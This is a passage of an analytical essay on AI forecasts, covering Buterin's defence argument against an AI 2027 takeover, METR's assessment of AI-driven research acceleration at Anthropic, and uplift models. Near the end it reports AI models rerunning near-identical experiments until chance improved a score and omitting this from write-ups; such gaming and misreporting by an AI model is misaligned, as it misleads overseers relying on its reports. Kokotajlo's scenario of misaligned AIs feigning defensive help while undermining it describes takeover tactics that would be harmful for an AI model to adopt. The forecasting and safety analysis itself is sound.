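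He also treats RSI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which implies another. He thinks models are already capable enough to transform the economy, and that the remaining obstacles will take a couple of decades to clear even if models stop improving. Superintelligence faces limits that no laboratory can remove. Developing the cures people expect from it, for instance, often requires trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years.

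Clinical trials are a good reason to doubt that recursive self-improvement would quickly cure cancer, but a poor one to doubt that it could lead to a takeover, because an AI would not need regulators to approve its drugs in order to seize power. The main limits on a takeover are human resistance, physical production and the strength of other AI systems.

### Defenders with strong AI of their own

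Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses those limits. Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and asks why only one side benefits from it. In *AI 2027*, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029 even in the bad ending, yet in mid-2030 people are about as vulnerable to a virus as they are today. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

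He estimates that better air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply and nearly everyone has the equipment, transmission would fall by a factor of 18. Measles is among the most contagious diseases, with each case infecting about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so that reduction would just about stop it. At the low end of Buterin's overall range, a factor of 10, measles would still spread. Constant sequencing of viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a weapon to spread undetected.

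Buterin doesn't claim that humans would win such a war cleanly. A good chance that an attack would partly fail may be enough, he thinks, to deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. His defences have three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker doesn't control them all.
- The attacker can't hack everyone's defences at once.
- The attacker doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

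He thinks the first could go either way. For the second, he expects software security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers with excellent bug-finding AI can fix flaws before release. In the short run, an attacker who was the only one with such an AI would find many flaws. For the third, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can analyse attempts to manipulate them, even if it is somewhat weaker than the manipulator. He admits that getting everyone to use one would be very difficult on the scenario's timetable, but thinks protecting politicians, officials and a few people in companies might be enough.

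Slow-diffusion forecasters doubt that a research speed-up will produce superintelligence, and they deny that capability soon becomes power. Buterin's case doesn't depend on either argument. He rejects the idea that one system will get so far ahead that the others no longer matter. He also rejects the idea that a superhuman AI would quickly overpower people who have strong AI themselves. He argues that trying to build a single dominant, well-meaning AI could make the world less safe, because nobody could oppose it if it turned out to be misaligned.

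The two replies to *AI 2027* partly conflict. Buterin's argument requires people to install filters, secure their software and adopt new habits within a few years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, much of this defence will arrive late. Evidence of slow adoption in 2027 would therefore support the slow-diffusion forecast but weaken the hope that defence can keep up with a fast takeoff.

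Kokotajlo's main objection in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) is that the defenders' AI might also be misaligned. He pointed out that in the race ending, nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. The leading AIs could conspicuously fund many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. He thought even an aligned AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

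Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seems tolerable if the attacker needs years to build physical infrastructure. He also suggested asking human experts to list the best defences themselves, so that people would become suspicious if the AI's list left out a good idea. Kokotajlo doubted that such an omission would convince enough people, but conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario's single biological strike.

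The outcome also depends on how suddenly AI improves. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the worst case as a sudden leap that lets whoever makes it discover all the other improvements before anyone else. Outsiders can measure how far apart the companies are in AI capability, but it is much harder to find out in advance whether any of their AIs would side with humans.

### Predictions for 2026 to 2028

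Narayanan and Kapoor say that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, and they make another prediction in the title of their June 2026 essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Buterin gives conditions for a successful defence but no dated forecast.

| Question | Slow diffusion | Effective defence |
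|---|---|---|
| How fast will capabilities rise? | No forecast; the thesis allows fast progress | No forecast; accepts fast progress for the argument |
| Will AI research change suddenly? | Automation grows gradually | No forecast |
| Will jobs disappear suddenly? | No; work shifts towards deciding and checking | No forecast |
| Can AI out-persuade people? | Not against their own interests, if they compete with trained people | Perhaps, but a loyal AI can help them resist |
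| Who gains in computer security? | Ordinary safeguards can keep AI under control | Attackers at first if only they have the best tools, defenders in the long run |
| Must rivals stay close to the leader? | No, since deployment sets the pace | Yes |

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately give no probabilities, and they consider the social effects of AI over the next three to five years "anyone's guess". When the *AI 2027* team asked them to describe 2035 or 2045, they declined because they think such detailed scenarios are meaningful only to people who already hold the superintelligence view. Kokotajlo similarly challenged Buterin to write a version of the story up to 2035 in which misaligned AIs fail to take over, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the defences before the AIs can undermine them.

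### Whether any result could count against the thesis

A critic can fairly complain that almost any news from the next two years would fit the slow-diffusion thesis. Slow AI progress would fit its prediction that the world stays normal, and if progress is fast, defenders of the thesis can say that the effects have yet to pass through the later stages. If hundreds of millions of people start using a product, defenders can call that deployment rather than diffusion. If AI automates every task people can specify, they can say that people still do the work in between. Even recursive self-improvement would fit, because they have already named it as an exception.

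Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In the guide, they call their thesis a very weak claim that is "almost tautological" to many readers. They answer that its core is a causal account of how AI affects society, not any particular effect. They were consistent about this in 2025, when disappointment with GPT-5 won them new supporters. They told those readers that a weak release was no reason to adopt the thesis and that a breakthrough would be no reason to abandon it.

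This answer weakens the charge that Narayanan and Kapoor explain away unfavourable evidence, because they also decline to count favourable evidence. It also means that years with little change don't support their thesis unless the fast forecast made such years less likely. Parts of their causal account can still be tested, because it implies that large economic effects come only after slow changes in how organisations work. If hospitals, law firms or factories successfully handed most of their decisions to AI within a year or two of a new model's release, the speed limits would be much weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor think, and this would be clear before 2045.

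## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The fast forecast's third premise is that AI speeds up AI research. In autumn 2026, evidence on this premise came from inside three leading companies, and it seems to conflict. Outside evaluators judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work. Some of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish between the share of code that AI writes, how much AI raises staff productivity, and the pace of progress.

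The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure of AI's effect on research speed to count, but the least informative. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in its August 2026 risk report that its AI, Claude, wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that company's pace has hardly changed.

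If AI writes 90% of the code, the productivity gain could still be almost any size. Engineers who used to spend most of the day typing code gain a lot by handing that work to AI, unless they now spend the day checking what it wrote. AI may also use twice as many lines for the same function, which raises its share of the code without adding anything useful. Staff also now ask for charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and these raise the share too but hardly help the research.

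Agents' running time has the same weakness. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total.

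### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they saw the scores of unreleased models but neither tried these models nor asked to.

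Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, so that models the company never released could go on the same timeline. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

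The real uncertainty is wider than that interval, which according to Brinsa covers only the error in each model's score. The estimated size of a recent gain also depends on how much harder the newest tasks are than the older ones. When METR varied its assumptions about this difference in difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

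The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison with those companies misleading. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster.

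A single jump could also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could fit one jump at Claude Mythos, which Anthropic revealed in spring 2026, with the same pace before and after it. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible, so the best argument against a one-off jump relies on models that nobody outside the company can test.

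### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Brinsa reports that another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR also found that, without people's help, AI could not yet make major advances in the core work of training models, although researchers saw early hints of this ability. So most of the measured speed-up came from people working faster with AI, which is well short of the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone.

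Even so, doubling the pace takes a lot of help. Cotra (2026) worked out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps.

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplies half of progress and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, and uses a factor of two to three.
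2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments). If computing power grows only as fast as before, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. This brings Cotra's guess to about 10, with "substantially more or less" plausible.

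The table applies the first two steps to each of METR's estimates. It assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the gain in pace and that algorithms account for half of all progress.

| Growth of AECI relative to the earlier rate | Pace from AI's part of the gain | Multiplier on algorithmic progress | Staff uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, lowest alternative | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4, all developers included | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
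| 1.9, main analysis | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.9, highest alternative | 2.52 | 4.0 | 16 |

In *AI 2027*, the multiplier on algorithmic progress is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. METR's main estimate puts Anthropic about where the scenario would have it in autumn 2026. If AI caused all of a doubling, the multiplier would already be 3, three months earlier than in the scenario. Mowshowitz also judges Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. With the estimate of 1.4, Anthropic would be barely past the scenario's early 2026 stage.

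The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 also matters for the slow forecast. A pace of 1.3 would fit any of CSET's four pictures of research, but a pace of 1.7, reached within about a year, fits the compounding picture best.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to check the third column of the table above.

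Anthropic gave commercial reasons for the redactions, saying the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He shared many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR also had reasons to be tactful. It acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic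 dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the finding. Their judgement deserves some weight even where readers cannot follow the reasoning, but it comes from one small team and concerns one company.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on the same day, shows how much a public summary can leave out. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure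 could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a factor of two. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so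 the announcement adds little to METR's finding.

### OpenAI's tasks and Google DeepMind's index

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, the writing of code that runs trained models for users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

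A rough calculation converts such success rates into uplift. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes the researcher an average of about 2.6 hours, an uplift of 1.1. At 46%, it takes just under two hours, an uplift of 1.5. Doubling the success rate therefore has a modest effect as long as people have to redo more than half of the tasks. The true gain may be larger, because a failed attempt is often partly useful and one researcher can run many agents at once.

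The success rate also depends on which tasks staff give the agents. Staff may have learned which tasks suit the agents, which would raise the rate even if the agents had not improved. Or they may have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the rate would understate the improvement.

OpenAI's spending is better evidence that its researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, but it could sell that computing power or use it for experiments, so it is unlikely to let staff use so much without expecting a benefit. The spending can't show how much the agents speed up model improvement, though.

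Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He may have meant something much weaker than full automation, or the company may have changed its view, but in either case his interview remark is weaker evidence than the index.

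Google's finding and METR's could both be right. Google's staff may get less out of AI than Anthropic's, or may have started using it heavily a few months later. Faster research also takes time to show up in an index, because a model can only be scored once it is finished. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos, lists as one of the index's limits that its slope reflects the work that went into building a model, not what the model later contributes. If this delay explains the difference, Google's index should start to rise faster in 2027.

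### Why asking the staff is unreliable

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up may be unreliable. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

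The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about work in late 2026. The developers' error is more troubling, because even after doing the work they thought AI had sped them up.

In a follow-up with newer tools, which METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. Some developers had refused to take part because they would sometimes have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. This problem will get worse as fewer people are willing to work without AI, so developer trials in their present form are unlikely to settle by 2028 how much AI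 speeds up their work.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have produced much higher numbers. Wunan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, relayed that the company's heaviest users of an earlier model reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few very high answers pulled it up. With Mythos, the figure rose to 4x.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues against taking the fourfold survey figure at face value. Anthropic had not disclosed exactly what it asked or how much effort had gone into the survey. People also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and they will overestimate their productivity gain if they count all of that as output. Redwood Research would rather ask employees who have thought hard about the question than an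 unbiased sample, and then convert their answers into an estimate of acceleration. It considers the disagreement unusually tractable, since its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the gain proved much higher than expected, and some people at Anthropic would presumably expect it later if the gain proved lower.

Surveys can also produce underestimates. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support the claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion about risk mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

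By October 2026, staff were reporting an average uplift of about 12 from the most capable internal model. According to Brinsa, this figure came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra finds it surprisingly close to the uplift of about 10 needed to double the pace. Using the first two steps above, an uplift of 12 multiplies the pace by about 2.2. But the match depends on labour and experiments mattering equally. If labour had half the weight of experiments, the same uplift would multiply the pace by about 1.6.

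### The public trend, and what could settle the question by 2028

Outsiders can measure the pace of AI progress only on models they can use. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether four public measures of capability had accelerated and found that three had. It prepared the data in four ways to check that the result did not depend on the method. In one, it drew a continuous line between record-setting models, because more frequent releases alone can otherwise look like faster progress.

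Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented these models, so the result is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic likewise attributed the upward bend in its index at the time of Mythos to human research, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautioned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect a jump in computing power.

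Epoch AI estimated in September that the best public ECI score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, so one release isn't enough to tell whether the rate has changed, but two more years of scores will be.

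| Date | Old rate, 14 points a year | Pace of 1.4 | Pace of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
| November 2027 | 188 | 194 | 202 |
| November 2028 | 202 | 213 | 230 |

By late 2027, a doubled rate would put the score 14 points above where the old rate would, a gap nearly three times the jump that Fable 5.2 made. A pace of 1.4 would be harder to tell from the old rate in 2027, but the difference should be clear by the end of 2028. The comparison works only if somebody keeps writing tests that are hard for the best models. Based on METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If companies agree to slow down, or keep their best models to themselves for longer, the public score could also keep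 rising at about the old rate while research inside the companies speeds up.

The public score can show how fast AI is improving, but not why. It is well established that AI now does a large part of the coding and some of the research at these companies. The claim that it has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic rests largely on data that only Anthropic and METR have seen. To test the cause, outsiders would need a company's index of its internal models, with the dates when staff could first use them, along with its training compute and headcount for the same months. If the index kept rising at twice the old rate while compute and headcount grew at the same rate as before, there would be few explanations other than AI.

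Most of these series already exist. Anthropic has AECI, Google DeepMind has its own index, and OpenAI included one in its November report. OpenAI's task figures would be more useful if it repeated the test with longer tasks, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks can only double once more before it approaches 100%. Google's index is the most valuable of the three for deciding between the forecasts. If it is still rising at a steady rate at the end of 2027, after another year of heavy AI use, either Anthropic's speed-up came largely from something other than AI, or AI speeds up research much less at some companies than at others.

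## Whether the research speed-up will keep growing

A company that doubles its pace of progress from 14 to 28 ECI points a year may stay at 28 indefinitely rather than keep accelerating. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, each generation of AI speeds up the work on the next by a larger factor. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in a 1964 paper that jefftk (2026) reread in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

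A simple model shows where the two cases part. Suppose that people and computing power supply one unit of progress a year without help from AI. Each unit makes the AI better at research, which yields a further r units before harder problems use up the advantage. Those r units yield r² more, and so on:

pace = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is below 1

The pace settles at 2 if r = 0.5 and at 5 if r = 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, so the pace keeps rising until something outside the model stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

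A pace of 2 is therefore compatible with either case. The cases differ in whether each gain is smaller or larger than the last. At r = 0.5 the pace goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, while at r = 1.1 it goes from 1 to 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6. An observer needs at least three readings to tell the cases apart, and METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is only one.

### From faster staff to faster progress

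In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated how much staff uplift speeds up research when experiments also need computing power. He used production functions, which are economic formulas that relate quantities of inputs to a quantity of output. He started from a figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

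1. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that output = √(code × other work). If AI helps only with code, eight times the code gives √8 = 2.83 times the output.
2. Suppose also that pace = uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45, with weights that Kwa takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With no extra computing power, an uplift of 2.83 gives a pace of 1.77. A pace of 2 takes an uplift of 3.52.

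The first step gives similar results whether or not code can replace other research work. If it can't, extra code alone barely helps, so researchers would shift their time away from coding. Code output could then rise eightfold only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast, and the time this freed would raise researchers' output about 2.75-fold. If code can replace other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding, so the same eightfold rise would imply a smaller gain per hour of coding, and their output would rise about 2.9-fold.

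The weak part of Kwa's estimate is the count of code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If the same holds at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, which implies a pace of about 1.7. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought the true increase in useful code might be nearer 2.5-fold than eightfold. The same two steps would then give an uplift of 1.6 and a pace of only 1.3.

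Kwa's formula requires an uplift of 3.5 to double the pace of progress, which is also far below Cotra's estimate of about 10. Kwa applies the formula to progress as a whole, whereas Cotra applies a similar one only to algorithmic progress, which must triple for total progress to double. Tripling it takes an uplift of 7.4 with Kwa's weights, and Cotra's allowance for research getting harder raises the requirement further. If staff surveys reported an uplift of 4, that would mean a doubled pace on Kwa's formula and a much smaller increase on Cotra's.

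Under either formula, each further increase in pace requires a larger increase in uplift. With Kwa's weights, doubling the uplift multiplies the pace by 1.46. So the speed-up can keep growing only if uplift grows very fast, or if computing power for experiments grows faster than it used to.

### How soon AI could automate coding

The AI Futures Project has a simple model of how fast uplift grows, with three inputs. They are today's coding uplift, the time d in which "uplift minus 1" doubles, and the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder (AC):

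months until AC = d × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and the AC arriving at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028. The table gives the number of months for other inputs, keeping the AC at an uplift of 20.

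| Coding uplift today | d = 3.5 months | d = 5 months | d = 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 27 |

The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it and depends only on the logarithms of the other two inputs. Setting the AC at 32, as the project's full model does in its median case, adds just three and a half months when d is 5. Today's uplift makes a large difference only if it is close to 1. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lower bound, based on METR's follow-up trial of developers.

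Yet the evidence for the doubling time comes mainly from surveys at one company. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025, and 4 with Mythos seven months later. Uplift minus 1 rose 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above the long-term trend in capability. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that uplift grows more slowly.

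The surveys also differ, since the first figure is a median among staff whom Anthropic selected for heavy use of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The project replies that exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration grows. This is right if staff overstate the gain by the same proportion each time, but a small error in a low first figure can change the doubling time a lot. If the true uplifts were 1.5 and then 2, the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled once in seven months. From an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of seven months puts the AC in early 2029, while 3.5 months puts it in November 2027.

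The trend also doesn't have to stay exponential. In the project's full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more kinds of coding task. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suggests it could instead lengthen if the AI's honesty and judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill. The project also extrapolated revenue and time horizons, and all three extrapolations gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, although the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

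Even an automated coder (AC) would not by itself cause runaway progress. If coding is half of the work and AI helps with nothing else, Kwa's formulas imply that a 20-fold coding uplift gives a 4.5-fold staff uplift and makes progress 2.3 times as fast. A much higher pace requires AI that also chooses good experiments and interprets them well.

### What the surprise of November 2026 implies

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%. They concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is closer than they had thought. But such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the measurement, so anyone who trusted the August model should expect SAR somewhat sooner and also put somewhat less trust in the 1.7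 figure. The forecasters looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

Their new extrapolations mostly put SAR between early 2027 and mid-2028. The median was February 2027 when they kept only the runs of their full model that match a pace of 1.7 in November, and it moved later when they also required a pace of 1.2 in May. Both figures are uncertain, but if they are right, the gain from AI rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. That would be direct evidence of a growing speed-up.

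Another of their methods assumes no further acceleration. It extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, which gives SAR by the end of 2027. If their scale for taste is right, a one-time gain would be enough to reach SAR, and whether the speed-up keeps growing would matter mainly for what happens afterwards.

### Reasons to expect it to level off

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart that sorted its research and development tasks by AI's share of the work. Narayanan replied on Substack that the chart did not imply superintelligence was near, because people were confusing six different things, none of which guarantees the next: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

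No tasks had yet reached Level 5, the highest on Anthropic's scale. Narayanan reads this level as full autonomy on a single task, which is much less than an AI building its successor. He uses software engineering as a precedent for how automation affects the pace of progress. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and the teams still need engineers.

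Narayanan also points to a "production-progress paradox" in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, since researchers who consult the same few models may end up with the same ideas. The argument is hard to test by 2028 because he thinks true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

Some evidence supports the human bottleneck he expects. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, discusses a study in which Anthropic's economists found that the company's agents spend more time waiting for human input than working, so the scarce resource is people's attention. Hochstein adds that the study doesn't cover whether idle agents matter to the business, and if they don't, the waiting doesn't indicate lost progress.

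METR's assessment, published several weeks after Narayanan's note, is a reply to one step in his argument, since it found faster progress at the company whose chart he was discussing. But METR measured well-specified tasks, where he would expect AI to help most. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the same chart and got a date of late 2027 for SAR. Extrapolating from delegated tasks to SAR assumes the remaining tasks resemble the ones AI already does, which Narayanan denies.

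He also recommends keeping the human bottleneck, which he considers essential for staying in control. He proposes that regulation should target fully closed research loops, which have no people in them, rather than thresholds of computing power. If companies keep people in the loop because a law requires it, that will not count against the fast forecast, which describes what happens without a deliberate slowdown.

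Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the model at the start of this section, his estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2 and a pace of no more than 1.25. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that holding the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

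Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. He published five weeks before METR's assessment, and a pace of 1.7 from AI is well above what such a weak loop would produce. But that pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If the pace settles at 1.7, r is about 0.4, less than half the value required for runaway acceleration. If the pace is still climbing, r could be higher. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and calls for better data.

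Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to the essay, he predicted that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" with or without one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on one. That is a fair point about danger, but whether AI speeds up its own development greatly affects when superhuman AI would arrive. If it arrived in the late 2030s, there would be a decade to build the defences and institutions that the slow-diffusion side relies on.

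### Tests of research judgement

Whether r rises depends largely on how well AI can do the parts of research that people still do. AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, published on 30 November 2026.

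To test whether AI could go through the whole process of invention, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for training a model further after its initial training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both had rerun almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out.

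The human technique was probably in the newer models' training data, but their results still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the technique from memory and did best. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

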